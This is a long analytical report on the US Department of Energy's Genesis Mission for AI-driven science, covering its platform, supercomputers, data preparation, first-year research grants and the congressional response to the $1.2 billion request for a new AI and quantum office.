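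Much of the system was still unfinished at the end of the first year. The Department of Energy (DOE) still wrote on its website that the mission "is building" the platform. After more than 450 people attended a Genesis hackathon, DOE called the result "a strong starting point" for connecting their work to the platform, which suggests that many teams had yet to move their everyday research onto it.

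Robotic laboratories are also at an early stage. In October 2026 DOE announced $30 million over three years for four test sites that will combine robots, AI and automated experiments (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026). Divided equally, that is $2.5 million a year for each site, which should be enough to develop methods that other laboratories can copy, but not to automate 28 large facilities.

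### Gil's "Internet of Science"

Under Gil's larger plan for the platform, instruments, computers and datasets in many places would form one network, and AI agents would work across all of it. An agent could find an old dataset at one laboratory, run a simulation at a second and request an experiment at a third. Gil called this an "Internet of Science" in the interview that Zhang published on 20 November 2026, and he had used the phrase as early as February, according to Broadband Breakfast.

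Speakers at the July summit compared the plan with ARPANET, the US government network that preceded the internet. *Inside the Genesis Mission Summit* (Apadula, 2026) reports that ARPANET grew from four nodes in 1969 to 111 in 1977. Apadula runs a firm that helps companies apply for federal money and is enthusiastic about the mission, but the comparison is worth testing.

ARPANET's main contribution was a set of shared rules that let different computers exchange data. Most of those computers already belonged to universities and other institutions, which had their own reasons to pay for them. The comparison is therefore a better argument for spending on common logins, data formats and software than for buying new supercomputers. Shared rules also cost much less than the machines they connect.

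Unlike a website, which can serve a million extra readers at little cost, an X-ray source can run for only so many hours a year. If AI agents make it easier to request experiments, the queue will get longer unless DOE adds instruments or staff. A successful Internet of Science could therefore increase the demand for physical laboratories.

DOE may not need to build every connection itself. Globus, a supplier of research software, says DOE laboratories and universities already use its tools to accept one another's logins and to move data between sites. Globus has a commercial interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with the IFP analysis, which advised DOE to be selective about which components it develops. A budget request that separated new components from those DOE can buy or reuse would be easier for Congress to judge.

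### The shortage of AI supercomputers

The first of the two costs Gil stresses is computing power. Demand from scientists would exceed supply even if every existing machine worked perfectly, because a computer built for simulation isn't always the best one for training AI models. Many simulations need very precise arithmetic, but AI models can usually learn with less precise arithmetic, and chips designed for that do far more calculations per second.

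The difference in precision also makes the machines' speeds hard to compare. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, performs about 1.8 exaflops, or 1.8 billion billion precise calculations a second. Nvidia advertised 2,200 exaflops for two new machines at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, but it was counting less precise calculations. The new machines will be much better for AI, but they won't run a conventional simulation 1,200 times faster than El Capitan.

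In October 2025, before the mission existed, DOE and its suppliers announced the two Argonne machines and two more for Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Wikipedia article *Genesis Mission* now lists all four as part of the mission.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main suppliers | Announced size | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | First half of 2026 |
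| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | None given at the announcement |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE, Oracle | About $1 billion together with Discovery | Early 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | About $1 billion together with Lux | 2028 |

The $1 billion for the Oak Ridge machines combines public and private money. A DOE official said at the time that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Scientists therefore won't have all of the capacity of Lux and Discovery, which AMD presents as machines for "AI for science". The share that DOE keeps matters as much as the number of chips, and any estimate of the remaining gap should count only that share.

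Gil told Power Magazine that DOE's supercomputers once drew 30 to 50 megawatts, whereas companies now plan data centres of a gigawatt or more, and a few of 10 gigawatts. The largest would draw at least 200 times as much power as a big DOE machine. DOE doesn't need to match that, since it isn't trying to serve a billion customers. But the gap explains why Gil wants companies to help, and a few hundred million dollars a year from Congress wouldn't close it alone.

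Quantum computers are a further expense. DOE launched an initiative called Quantum Genesis in June 2026 to meet its 2028 target for error-correcting machines. Burt (2026) notes in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that many in the industry expect practical ones later this decade or early in the next. A delay would do little harm to the rest of the platform, which can run on conventional computers.

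### Making old data usable by AI

Gil's other large cost is data. In November he told Wilkinson that "a huge amount of effort" was still necessary to make existing datasets AI-ready, meaning a computer can find, read and learn from them without a specialist's help. This work gets less attention than supercomputers, but more computing power can't make up for data that nobody can interpret.

Researchers first have to clean the data, which means finding faulty sensor readings, duplicate records and missing values and deciding whether to correct or remove them. This takes judgement, because a strange reading could be a broken detector or a discovery. If they delete every unusual result, the AI model won't learn from the cases that may matter most.

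The researchers then label the data. A temperature reading is of little use without its unit, the time, the material and the instrument settings. For older experiments, some of that information may exist only in a paper notebook or in the memory of someone close to retirement. AI can help read notebooks and suggest labels, but people who know the experiment still need to check the labels.

Engineers next convert the data to a common format, because two laboratories may record the same measurement in different units or store it in files that only their own software can open. The engineers record every change so that later users can trace a surprising result back to the original measurement.

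Large datasets are slow to move. Sending the 300 petabytes behind Brookhaven's physics model over a connection of 400 gigabits a second would take about 69 days, even if nothing else used the line. It often makes more sense to move the AI model to the data, so the laboratory holding the data needs enough computing power of its own.

Access control may be the hardest step to automate. The platform is supposed to include data from the National Nuclear Security Administration, some of it secret, and companies that use DOE's laboratories will want to protect their own results. Staff have to decide who can see each dataset and which AI models can train on it, since a model can sometimes reveal details of its training data. Combining two datasets that are harmless separately can also expose something sensitive. Gil said in February that DOE's teams were already using AI to attack the system and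 to defend it.

Congress has already paid for some of this work. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act provided $150 million for AI models and for scientific data that is "structured, cleaned, and preprocessed", but the money was available only until 30 September 2026. The National Science Foundation has also announced up to $100 million for AI-ready datasets and more than $80 million for data infrastructure as part of its contribution to Genesis. These sums indicate the rough scale of spending, but they cover many fields and don't show what it would cost to prepare DOE's own archives.

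### One-off and yearly costs

Buying a supercomputer or cleaning an old archive is mostly a one-off expense, but both lead to bills that return every year.

| Part of the platform | Mostly paid once | Paid again and again |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Machines, buildings, power connections | Electricity, staff, repairs, and new machines after several years |
| AI models | First round of training | Retraining, testing, fees for commercial models |
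| Old datasets | Cleaning, labelling, conversion | Storage, backups, security |
| New datasets | Automatic labelling at the instrument | Processing and checking each new experiment |
| Shared software | Logins, gateway, connections between laboratories | Updates, user support, defence against attacks |
| Robotic laboratories | Robots and control systems | Materials, maintenance, technicians |

Electricity alone can be a large expense. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, a 30-megawatt supercomputer running all year would use about $18 million of electricity, and a 50-megawatt one about $31 million. A one-gigawatt centre would use about $613 million, more than half of the $1.2 billion that the administration requested for its new AI and quantum office. Companies may pay part of these bills in return for computing time, but the agreements would have to last as long as the machines.

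Free access to commercial models doesn't remove the yearly cost. Microsoft is spreading its $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, according to Burt. Google Cloud is offering its Gemini models to tens of thousands of laboratory users for one year. When those offers end, DOE will have to negotiate new ones, pay for the service or move its scientists to other models. Open-weight models such as Genesis-Science-1 could reduce the fees, but DOE would still need computers to run the models.

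DOE has not published a total cost for the platform. The closest figure to an initial cost is the $320 million it announced in December 2025 for projects to begin building it, which excludes much of what companies are providing and most of the later running costs. An exact ten-year figure would be unrealistic because chip prices and AI models change quickly, but DOE could publish a range of costs for small, medium and large versions of the platform. It could list purchases separately from yearly costs and state its own share of each machine's computing time.

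## The first year's research awards

The $320 million that the Department of Energy (DOE) announced on 10 December 2025 was the first money to carry the Genesis name, and most of it went to the national laboratories. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) lists four kinds of work that it funded. Four laboratories received $40 million for the American Science Cloud, and Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which builds AI models for several sciences at once, as Zhang reported. DOE also funded 14 projects in robotics and automated experiments, and 37 "foundational" projects whose teams organise existing data and train models on it. If $70 million was the full cost of the cloud and the consortium, the other 51 projects received an average of about $4.9 million each.

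DOE announced these awards only 16 days after Trump signed the order, too soon to have run a new competition. It attributed the funding to the "Working Families Tax Cut", the administration's name for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and to DOE's other appropriations. Besides the $150 million for scientific AI models and data, the act contained $115 million for AI work at the nuclear security agency. Even if DOE spent both sums entirely on these awards, at least $55 million must have come from the rest of its budget.

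### From 26 challenges to a call for proposals

DOE published its list of 26 national challenges on 12 February 2026, about three weeks after the order's deadline for drawing one up. The challenges include practical problems, such as predicting how much water power plants will have, and basic science, such as "Unifying Physics from Quarks to Cosmos". In July Gil said DOE would expand several challenges and add new ones, for a total of 33, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

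The first open competition for Genesis funding began on 17 March 2026, when DOE invited proposals for a share of $293.76 million. Seventeen of the call's 21 topics came from the list of challenges, and the other four covered needs common to the whole mission. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the two grant sizes offered.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
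| Sum for the whole team | $500,000 to $750,000 | $6 million to $15 million |
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Purpose | Try AI in a particular way of working and measure the advantage | Develop an approach that has already shown promise |
| Required partners | At least two of these: a national laboratory, a company, a university or non-profit | A national laboratory and a company, with a university or non-profit encouraged |

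The Phase II range of $6 million to $15 million over three years follows from the Phase I range. Phase I grants of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months equal about $667,000 to $1 million a year. DOE wanted Phase II teams to work at three to five times that yearly rate, which is $2 million a year at the low end and $5 million at the high end.

American universities, companies, non-profits and the national laboratories could lead a team. Foreign institutions and other federal agencies could join teams but not lead them. The lead researcher did not have to be a US citizen. A researcher could lead only one application but take part in any number of others. Each topic was divided into focus areas, and an institution could lead only one application in each area.

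DOE expected the companies on a project to receive no more than about a fifth of its budget in total. Companies also had to cover at least 20 percent of the cost of their own research, or at least 50 percent for commercial demonstrations. Under these rules, most of the public money goes to laboratories and universities, while companies still have a reason to take part.

### How DOE chose

Experts reviewed the proposals on their merits, and applicants had to list anyone whose ties to the team ruled them out as a reviewer. Each Phase I team had to propose a specific research workflow that uses AI, such as simulating a material, making it and testing it. DOE gave reviewers extra questions for Phase II proposals in applied technology.

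In April, DOE added the availability of computing resources to the factors it could weigh alongside reviewers' opinions when selecting proposals. A team could therefore write an excellent proposal and lose because DOE had no computer time for it. DOE is well placed to count such cases, and the count would be direct evidence for Gil's complaint about the shortage of AI supercomputers.

DOE changed its usual procedure because it received what it called "an unusually large number" of applications. By late April, it was assigning them all to a single programme manager before distributing them around the department. Gil told Axios in June that the total was more than 5,000, about two and a half times that of DOE's next largest call. The deadline for Phase I applications was 1 May and DOE announced its choices 82 days later, on 22 July, an average of about 60 proposals a day.

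### The winners

Universities did much better in this competition than in the December awards. The Department of Energy says that universities lead 168 of the 278 projects it selected in July, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Companies are far more common as partners, and they account for 157 of the 342 institutions taking part, more than any other group.

Many of the projects address closely related problems. In August, DOE's Biological and Environmental Research programme, which covers fields from microbes to the atmosphere, published a summary of the 58 July projects it supports. Thirteen of them concern cloud physics and atmospheric turbulence. This overlap may be useful in Phase I, since DOE can compare several approaches to one problem for less than the cost of a single large Phase II grant. A Phase II project may also combine several Phase I teams, so a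 good method can continue even if its original team does not win a Phase II grant on its own.

Nuclear News reported that the largest July award, $60 million for a nuclear project called Prometheus, was a Phase II grant. The other 277 were probably Phase I grants, since DOE had said it expected most of the year's awards to be Phase I and its July announcement describes no other large grant. On 8 October, DOE added 12 more Phase II projects, together worth $159 million, and six more Phase I projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The 12 awards average $13.25 million, close to the top of the range. DOE also announced $96 million for early-career researchers that day, which Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) lists separately from the Genesis projects.

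### Four of the projects

Prometheus received by far the largest award. The project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, aims to halve the time it takes to develop nuclear reactors and the cost of running them. The team will use AI at each stage, from design and licensing to manufacturing, construction and operation, with people checking the work. The award is four times the $15 million ceiling in DOE's guidance, and the federal grants website lists a maximum of $16 million for the call. DOE gave no reason for the exception in its July announcement.

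The goal is clear, but the three-year grant will probably end before anyone can tell whether it was met. Few new reactors go from first design to operation in three years, and a reactor has to run for years before its owner knows the operating costs. DOE will need earlier tests. It could measure how long engineers take to prepare a licence application with the AI tools and how many mistakes the regulator finds, and compare both with a recent application prepared without the tools.

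A project at the University of New Mexico is more typical in size. Physicists there and at Los Alamos National Laboratory are searching for some of the rarest events in the universe. Detectors usually ignore signals below a set strength because most are noise, so they also discard some real events. The team received $750,000 for nine months to train AI to recover these events, according to the university's *Five UNM PA faculty selected for Genesis Mission* (2026). Nine months is enough for a fair test, in which the physicists could add artificial signals of known strength to real detector noise and count how many the AI and the conventional method each find at the same rate of false alarms.

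At Florida State University, Mayly Sanchez and Harrison Prosper lead a project for DUNE, an experiment that will send particles called neutrinos 800 miles through the Earth. DUNE may help explain why the universe contains far more matter than antimatter. To interpret the results, physicists have to compare them with computer simulations, which are not yet accurate enough. Improving a simulation by hand can take years, so the team is training an AI model on millions of recorded neutrino collisions, according to the university. As a Phase I project, the project should cost between $500,000 and $750,000. An obvious test is to hold back some of the recorded collisions from training and see whether the revised simulation predicts them better than the old one.

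One of the October projects, led by the University of California San Diego, plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger and use it to train AI models. RNA carries genetic instructions within a cell, and its shape affects what it does. DOE hopes the models will help scientists engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. Of the four projects, this one is most like AlphaFold, an example Gil likes to cite, because much of the work is building the dataset that an AI model needs. DOE disclosed only the total for the 12 October awards, so the best estimate of this project's cost is the average, $13.25 million.

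### What the success rate can show

DOE counts 297 projects in its first-year cohort and received more than 5,000 proposals, so the success rate was slightly below 5.9 percent. The size of the budget made a rate this low almost inevitable. Spending all $293.76 million on Phase II would have funded 19 teams at $15 million each or 48 at $6 million. Spending it all on Phase I would have funded 391 to 587 teams, still fewer than 12 percent of applicants.

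Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the "remarkable number of high-quality proposals" pointed to "even greater opportunities for future investment". The number of proposals alone can't establish that. The call covered most of the physical sciences and much of biology and engineering, so a great many researchers could find a suitable topic. Because each researcher could join any number of teams, the 5,000 proposals may represent far fewer than 5,000 separate groups. Some applicants may have been seeking any available funding after losing grants elsewhere. DOE also let applicants use AI to help with proposals if they disclosed it, which makes an extra application easier to write.

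The most useful figure would be the number of proposals that reviewers considered worth funding but DOE turned down for lack of money. About 4,700 proposals failed. If a tenth of them deserved a Phase I grant, funding them would have cost between $235 million and $353 million, or between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion if half did. DOE has the reviewers' assessments and could publish the count without naming anyone.

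When success rates are low, researchers spend more time on proposals that are not funded. If an average proposal took its team 100 hours, the unsuccessful ones took 470,000 hours, or about 235 years of full-time work. Some of that work will be useful in later proposals, but the programme is meant to make scientists more productive, which is a reason to match the size of a call to its budget. DOE could ask for two-page outlines first and invite full proposals only from the teams with the best outlines.

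### The missing project and the larger total

DOE announced 278 projects in July and 18 in October, which makes 296, but it counts 297. Prometheus can't be the missing project, because it is already among the 278 on the Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026). DOE may have added a project between the two announcements without publicising it, or someone may have miscounted. Neither announcement explains the difference, but the success rate is 5.9 percent with either total.

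DOE did not give a total dollar amount for the July awards, but it can be estimated from the competition's rules. This table counts every July project except Prometheus as Phase I, and its last column assumes that DOE pays for each Phase II project in three equal annual installments.

| Awards | Number | Full value | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, July and October | 283 | $142 million to $212 million | $142 million to $212 million |
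| Prometheus | 1 | $60 million | $20 million |
| Other Phase II, October | 12 | $159 million | $53 million |
| Total | 296 | $361 million to $431 million | $215 million to $285 million |

The full value is $67 million to $137 million more than the $293.76 million DOE had available. But the first-year cost fits within that amount even if every Phase I team received the maximum. Most likely, DOE has set aside enough for the first year of each Phase II project and expects Congress to provide the rest. Its guidance supports this reading, since the $293.76 million consists of "prior and current fiscal year funds" and "future year funding depends on future congressional appropriations".

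Both $293 million and around $400 million can be correct totals for the same competition. The smaller figure is money that Congress has already provided. The larger one includes about $146 million for the second and third years of the Phase II projects, which Congress may not have appropriated yet.

Even the first-year money was not certain when DOE announced the winners. DOE stated in July that selecting a project for negotiations was "not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding", and that it could withdraw for any reason before signing. The agreements are also more flexible than ordinary research grants. Some pay a team's costs as they arise, while others pay only when the team reaches a milestone. If some negotiations fail or teams miss milestones, DOE will spend less than the amounts in the table.

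### What happens if funding stays flat

Phase I teams can finish their nine months whatever Congress decides about fiscal 2027, because DOE is paying them from money it already has. DOE will review each project after at least six months, and those it does not choose for Phase II will end. Passing the review makes a team eligible to apply but does not guarantee that money will be available in its field. DOE said from the start that "only a small fraction" would advance to Phase II.

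Phase I teams have until 17 December 2026 to submit their Phase II proposals, according to the Office of Science's page for the call. The deadline is less than five months after DOE announced the first winners, before any of them can have had a six-month review, and six days after DOE's current stopgap funding runs out. Teams therefore have to ask for three years of money with only early results and without knowing the size of DOE's budget.

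DOE also plans a second competition in fiscal 2027 for both sizes of grant. Suppose that one Phase I team in ten wins a Phase II grant and that DOE repeats the Phase I round at the same size. The year's costs would then be roughly as follows:

| Cost in fiscal 2027 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Second year of the 13 existing Phase II projects | $73 million |
| First year of 28 new Phase II projects | $56 million to $140 million |
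| Another 283 Phase I projects | $142 million to $212 million |
| Total | $271 million to $425 million |

Another $294 million would cover the bottom of this range but not the middle, and the table leaves out new teams that go straight to Phase II. Even flat funding might not provide that much, because part of the first year's money was left over from earlier budgets and can be spent only once. If the money falls short, DOE can run a smaller Phase I round, promote fewer teams or give existing Phase II projects less than they expected. Cutting the new Phase I round would do the least damage to existing work, but it would shut out newcomers and many of the 4,700 teams that failed the first time.

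Budget pressure would grow the following year, because Phase II projects last three years and each new group would start before the previous one finished. If DOE funded 28 new projects a year, it would be paying for 69 by fiscal 2028, the original 13 plus two later groups of 28. At DOE's standard rates, the 56 newer projects alone would cost between $112 million and $280 million a year. The programme would therefore need a growing budget for its first three years to keep to its own plan.

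These figures support a moderate version of Gil's case. Continuing the grants as DOE designed them would probably require tens of millions of dollars a year more than Congress has provided so far, or perhaps one or two hundred million. The figures don't support a billion-dollar increase for research grants alone, which DOE would need only if it promoted far more teams than it has said it will. Giving all 283 Phase I teams a Phase II grant, for instance, would cost between $1.7 billion and $4.2 billion over three years.

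### Results so far

When DOE announced the call in March, Gil said the mission's goal was for many fields to have their own version of AlphaFold. "Success is that there will be 100 of those stories," he said, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*. The 13 Phase II projects would each need several major successes to produce that many, so he was presumably thinking of the whole decade.

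Most of the finished work that DOE has presented began before the grants. One example is the nuclear and particle physics model that Brookhaven researchers showed to Gil in February. The model improves as it gets larger, which is a real technical result but not a discovery about particles. In two of the July projects, a team at MIT plans to apply the model to other detectors and colliders, and a team at Lawrence Livermore plans to extend it to more types of data.

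DOE also has a new platform that can run experiments on microbes with little human help. Wright announced it in December 2025 at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state and said it would support Genesis. The laboratory must have started on it well before Trump signed the order, so it is better evidence of what DOE can contribute to the mission than of what the mission has produced.

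In October, Gil said that the new Phase II teams "have already demonstrated what is possible" when scientists combine AI with their data and expertise. This is probably partly true, since DOE let teams skip Phase I if they believed they had already met its goals, and all 12 October teams did so. But they achieved any results they had by then without a Genesis grant from this competition. DOE's project descriptions cover only planned work. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin, a continually updated computer model, of its test reactor, and Fermilab will design microchips that can survive in space.

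The first evidence from the competition itself should come from the Phase I reviews in early 2027. Because every team has to compare its AI method with the standard method, DOE will have nearly 300 comparisons across dozens of fields. These will be far more informative if DOE publishes the failures as well as the successes.

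## The $1.2 billion request and Congress's response

On 23 January 2026, two months after creating the Genesis Mission, Trump signed the fiscal 2026 budget, the first full-year budget since the mission began. It gave the Department of Energy (DOE) no money for a separate Genesis office. Ten weeks later, the administration asked Congress for such an office, with a budget of $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027. Neither chamber's appropriations committee agreed, although both were willing to support the mission in other ways.

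### Genesis money in fiscal 2026

DOE paid for the mission's first year from budgets it already had. According to IFP, most of the money came from regular annual appropriations, mainly through the Office of Science, and from Laboratory Directed Research and Development funds, the part of a national laboratory's budget that its managers can spend on research they choose. The rest came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which provided $150 million for scientific AI and $115 million for the nuclear security agency.

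Using existing budgets let DOE start quickly, but Congress never voted on a total for Genesis. DOE awarded $320 million in December 2025 and offered $293.76 million in a competition it opened in March 2026. Together, these come to about $614 million, the closest figure to a total. Even if all of the act's $265 million went into those two rounds, at least $349 million came from ordinary appropriations, some from earlier years. The $614 million excludes anything the laboratories spent from their own funds.

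Congress had little chance to do more. Trump had sent his fiscal 2026 request months before he announced the mission, which was only six weeks old when the House took up the final text on 8 January (Congressional Record, 2026). The fiscal 2027 budget was the first in which the administration could request money for Genesis and Congress could respond.

### The office DOE wanted

Trump's request of 3 April 2026 included $1.2 billion for an Office of AI and Quantum. *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, the Department of Energy's written case to Congress, describes the office as "the program office responsible for Genesis Mission delivery". The office would coordinate spending on the mission, train staff, manage shared equipment and track performance. It would work with the Office of Science and the nuclear security agency without replacing either.

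There is a good argument for such an office. Six parts of DOE, each with its own priorities, supervise the 17 laboratories. A physics programme has little reason to pay for a login system that biologists will also use. An office with its own budget could pay for shared parts of the platform, and members of Congress could find the cost in one place.

Most of the money, however, seems to have been for supercomputers. DOE wrote that the office would support "multiple AI supercomputers" at Argonne and Oak Ridge, citing its October 2025 announcements of Equinox, Solstice, Lux and Discovery. DOE would also upgrade buildings and equipment and form more partnerships with companies. With the Office of Science, it would explore competitions that reward teams for demonstrating useful quantum computers.

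DOE gave Congress very little detail on the cost. It listed the whole $1.2 billion as a single line, without separating the costs of buying machines, running them, improving buildings and managing the mission. In a table of spending by location, DOE assigned all of it to its Washington headquarters and none to Argonne or Oak Ridge, where the computers would be. That entry is probably a placeholder, and it does not show how many machines the money would buy.

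A rough calculation shows why the division matters. Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. At an assumed $35,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3.5 billion, almost three times the request, so DOE could not buy the machine outright. Running it is much cheaper. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, Solstice would draw 200 megawatts. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost

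200 × 8,760 × $70 ≈ $123 million a year.

The $1.2 billion could therefore pay for many years of electricity or for about a third of the chips. DOE's agreements with its suppliers determine which of these costs it must pay, but the budget document does not give the terms of those agreements.

The $1.2 billion request covered only part of what the administration wanted for Genesis, because other offices would also fund research for the mission. IFP points out that Trump requested money for an office to support the mission, not directly for the mission itself. The Department of Energy also called AI, and Genesis in particular, a primary focus of its separate request for the Office of Science, even though it proposed to cut that office's budget by $1.1 billion.

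DOE needed Congress to approve its budget, but it could reorganize its staff without waiting for Congress. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, a briefing for members, lists three new offices already established under Gil: one for AI and Quantum, one for fusion, and one for technology roadmaps.

### Reusing money from the infrastructure law

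The administration proposed to take the $1.2 billion from unobligated balances under the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 rather than from new money. That law funded roads, power lines, batteries and carbon capture, among other things.

The transfer to the new office was the smaller of two. The administration also wanted to move $3.5 billion to Baseload Power, a programme to upgrade power stations and keep some from closing, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also proposed cancelling $15.2 billion in DOE's remaining infrastructure balances.

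A transfer helped the administration by making its request for new appropriations look smaller. In May, the Congressional Research Service put DOE's total request at $59.3 billion, up 21 percent from fiscal 2026. In June, after the House committee had left the transfers out of its own calculation, the figure fell to $54.5 billion, up 11 percent, although Trump had not changed his plans for the office.

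DOE can spend a leftover balance only once. That suits buying a supercomputer, which is mostly a one-time expense, but DOE said some of the $1.2 billion would pay for operating the machines, and staff, power and repairs cost money every year. If Congress had agreed to the transfer, DOE would have needed another source for those costs in fiscal 2028, probably ordinary appropriations.

### The House committee's bill

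The House Appropriations Committee left out both transfers. Its energy and water bill, H.R. 9022, supports Genesis through the Office of Science, for which it recommends $8.525 billion. In its summary, the committee promised more support for supercomputing, quantum computing and AI, "including the Trump Administration's Genesis Mission", but did not specify an amount for the mission.

The committee approved the bill on 20 May 2026. The Congressional Research Service dates the approval to 22 April, but that can't be right, because the bill's sponsors didn't release it until 14 May (Picon, 2026, *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*). The energy and water subcommittee approved it the next day, and the full committee took it up the following Wednesday (Hill Heat, 2026, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Energy and Water Development*). The printed text of *H.R. 9022* (House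 of Representatives, 2026) gives 22 May as the day the committee sent the bill to the House, so the research service probably wrote April for May.

The House bill would give the Office of Science $275 million more than its fiscal 2026 appropriation of $8.25 billion, which limits how much new money the bill could add for Genesis. The committee puts the increase at only $125 million because it compares the bill's total with a higher "program level" for fiscal 2026. If DOE spent the entire increase on Genesis, the mission would gain between 10 and 23 percent of the $1.2 billion request. It could gain more only if DOE or the committee moved money from other research, and the office has many other demands on its budget, including rising costs at its large facilities.

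DOE had requested the $1.2 billion in a single budget line, and the committee's main complaint was a lack of information. In its report on the bill, the committee supported the mission but asked DOE for more detail on "program costs and infrastructure needs", according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. It also told the Office of Science to review its major projects, citing rising costs and delays.

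At the subcommittee meeting, Tom Cole, who chairs the full committee, praised the bill for its "support for the White House's Genesis Mission", according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological research societies. The subcommittee's chairman, Chuck Fleischmann, represents the Tennessee district that includes Oak Ridge, where two of the supercomputers would go. His district had much to gain, so he must have had reasons beyond indifference to AI for leaving the money out.

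Fleischmann also protected the Office of Science from Trump's proposed cut. Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, offered an amendment to cut the office's budget to the president's request, and the committee defeated it by voice vote after Fleischmann strongly opposed it. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, put the cut at $1.86 billion, but the two budgets differed by $1.39 billion, so the association's figure may be a misprint. The vote mattered for Genesis because the Office of Science runs the research grants and much of the computing the mission depends on.

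Picon (2026) reported in *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills* that House leaders planned a floor debate on the bill for late June and that members had filed amendments on data centres and energy prices. But by early July the full House had not taken up the bill.

### The Senate committee's ceiling

Senators took much longer. In late July, appropriators were stuck on their full-year bills and already considering a stopgap, according to *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (Picon, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its energy and water text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year and 29 days before DOE's temporary funding was due to run out. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) described the bills the committee released that day as drafts.

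The committee recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices, according to Wilkinson, who took the figure from the bill's explanatory statement. Wilkinson did not name the offices or give their shares. The Office of Science is very likely one of the three, since it ran the mission's first grant competition.

A ceiling allows an agency to spend up to a stated sum, so DOE could spend all, some or none of the $467.8 million on Genesis. A floor would require the agency to spend at least a stated sum. H.R. 9022 sets both in its provisions on the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps may spend no more than $5,000 on official receptions, while the Army office that oversees it must spend at least $1 million on work that includes improving communication with Congress.

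A ceiling on Genesis spending does not normally add to an office's budget. If senators give an office $1 billion and let it spend up to $100 million on Genesis, the office still has $1 billion in total. Its managers have to choose between Genesis and their other programmes, and those with tight budgets may spend well below the limit.

The ceiling's legal force depends on how Congress writes the final law. Congress sometimes incorporates parts of an explanatory statement into the act by reference, as the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* explains, and those parts then bind the agency. But this statement accompanies only the Senate committee's draft. Negotiators from the two chambers could raise, lower or drop the ceiling, or turn it into a floor.

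At first sight, the Senate committee offered 39 percent of the request:

467.8 / 1,200 ≈ 0.39.

The $1.2 billion request and the Senate committee's $467.8 million cover different work. The request was for one office, in addition to funding for Genesis work elsewhere in DOE. The committee's figure is for all Genesis-related work in three offices, and may include projects that DOE was already planning to fund. If both sums covered the same work, the committee's offer would probably be less than 39 percent of the request.

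A comparison with the mission's first year is more useful, though also imperfect. The ceiling is about $146 million below the $614 million that DOE awarded or offered that year, but about $119 million above the portion known to have come from ordinary appropriations, which was at least $349 million. Whether the Senate draft would let Genesis grow depends on how much of the first year's money was one-time funding from the 2025 tax law. DOE could settle the question by publishing its Genesis spending by account and year.

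The sum would probably be enough to continue the research grants. Under the earlier flat-funding assumptions, existing Phase II teams, new Phase II teams and another Phase I round would cost $271 million to $425 million in fiscal 2027. That would leave $43 million to $197 million of the ceiling for computing, data and everything else. A year's electricity for Solstice, at the price assumed above, would use $123 million of that remainder. DOE could run its grants and keep building software, but could not also buy large machines without much more help from companies.

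### What the committees refused

The House appropriations committee sent its bill to the floor without the $1.2 billion the White House had requested, and the Senate appropriations committee published a draft with a much smaller sum. Wilkinson wrote that both chambers "rejected" the request, but these decisions came from the committees. Congress had not made a final decision when Wilkinson's article appeared on 23 November.

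The request also had several parts, and the committees did not treat them all alike. House Republicans presented their support for the mission as an achievement, and the Senate committee was prepared to let DOE spend almost half a billion dollars on it. A member of Congress could vote for Genesis and against the new office without contradiction.

Both committees refused the office a $1.2 billion budget. The House committee also turned down a separate budget for the Office of Fusion, another of the new offices under Gil, so it may generally prefer the existing Office of Science. But it accepted the administration's reorganisation of DOE's former renewable energy office, including its new name, the Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation.

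DOE can't easily replace the money from elsewhere in its budget, because yearly spending laws usually bar agencies from shifting funds to start a new programme or to expand one for which Congress has denied money. H.R. 9022 includes such a rule for the Army Corps, and DOE's part of the law normally has a similar one. Gil can still coordinate the mission with existing staff, but he would struggle to give the new office a large budget of its own.

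Congress had no objection in principle to reusing infrastructure funds. In fiscal 2026 it moved $1.5 billion of them to DOE's energy programmes, according to *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*, by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. For fiscal 2027, however, the House committee proposed reusing only $210 million from previous years.

The same House bill would take back $2.8 billion of infrastructure money from DOE programmes, including one for carbon dioxide pipelines, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The committee chose to cancel this money rather than use part of it for the new office, which would have needed less than half that amount.

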